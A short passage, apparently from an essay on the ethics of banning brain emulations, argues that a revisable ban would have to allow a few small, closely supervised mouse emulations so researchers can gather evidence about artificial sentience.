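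Either kind of revision needs new evidence, and the ban itself could prevent researchers from getting it. Without an emulated mouse, they can't test whether its brain activity changes under a simulated anaesthetic as a living mouse's does, or whether it goes back to a place where it was hurt. Those tests wouldn't prove whether the mouse felt pain, but they would provide the kind of evidence that Birch's panels would want. Butlin and Lappas likewise expect that real progress in understanding artificial consciousness will require experimental systems. A revisable ban would therefore need to allow a few small, closely supervised emulations. Otherwise, legislators in 2050 could still be having the same debate that Metzinger and his critics are having now.
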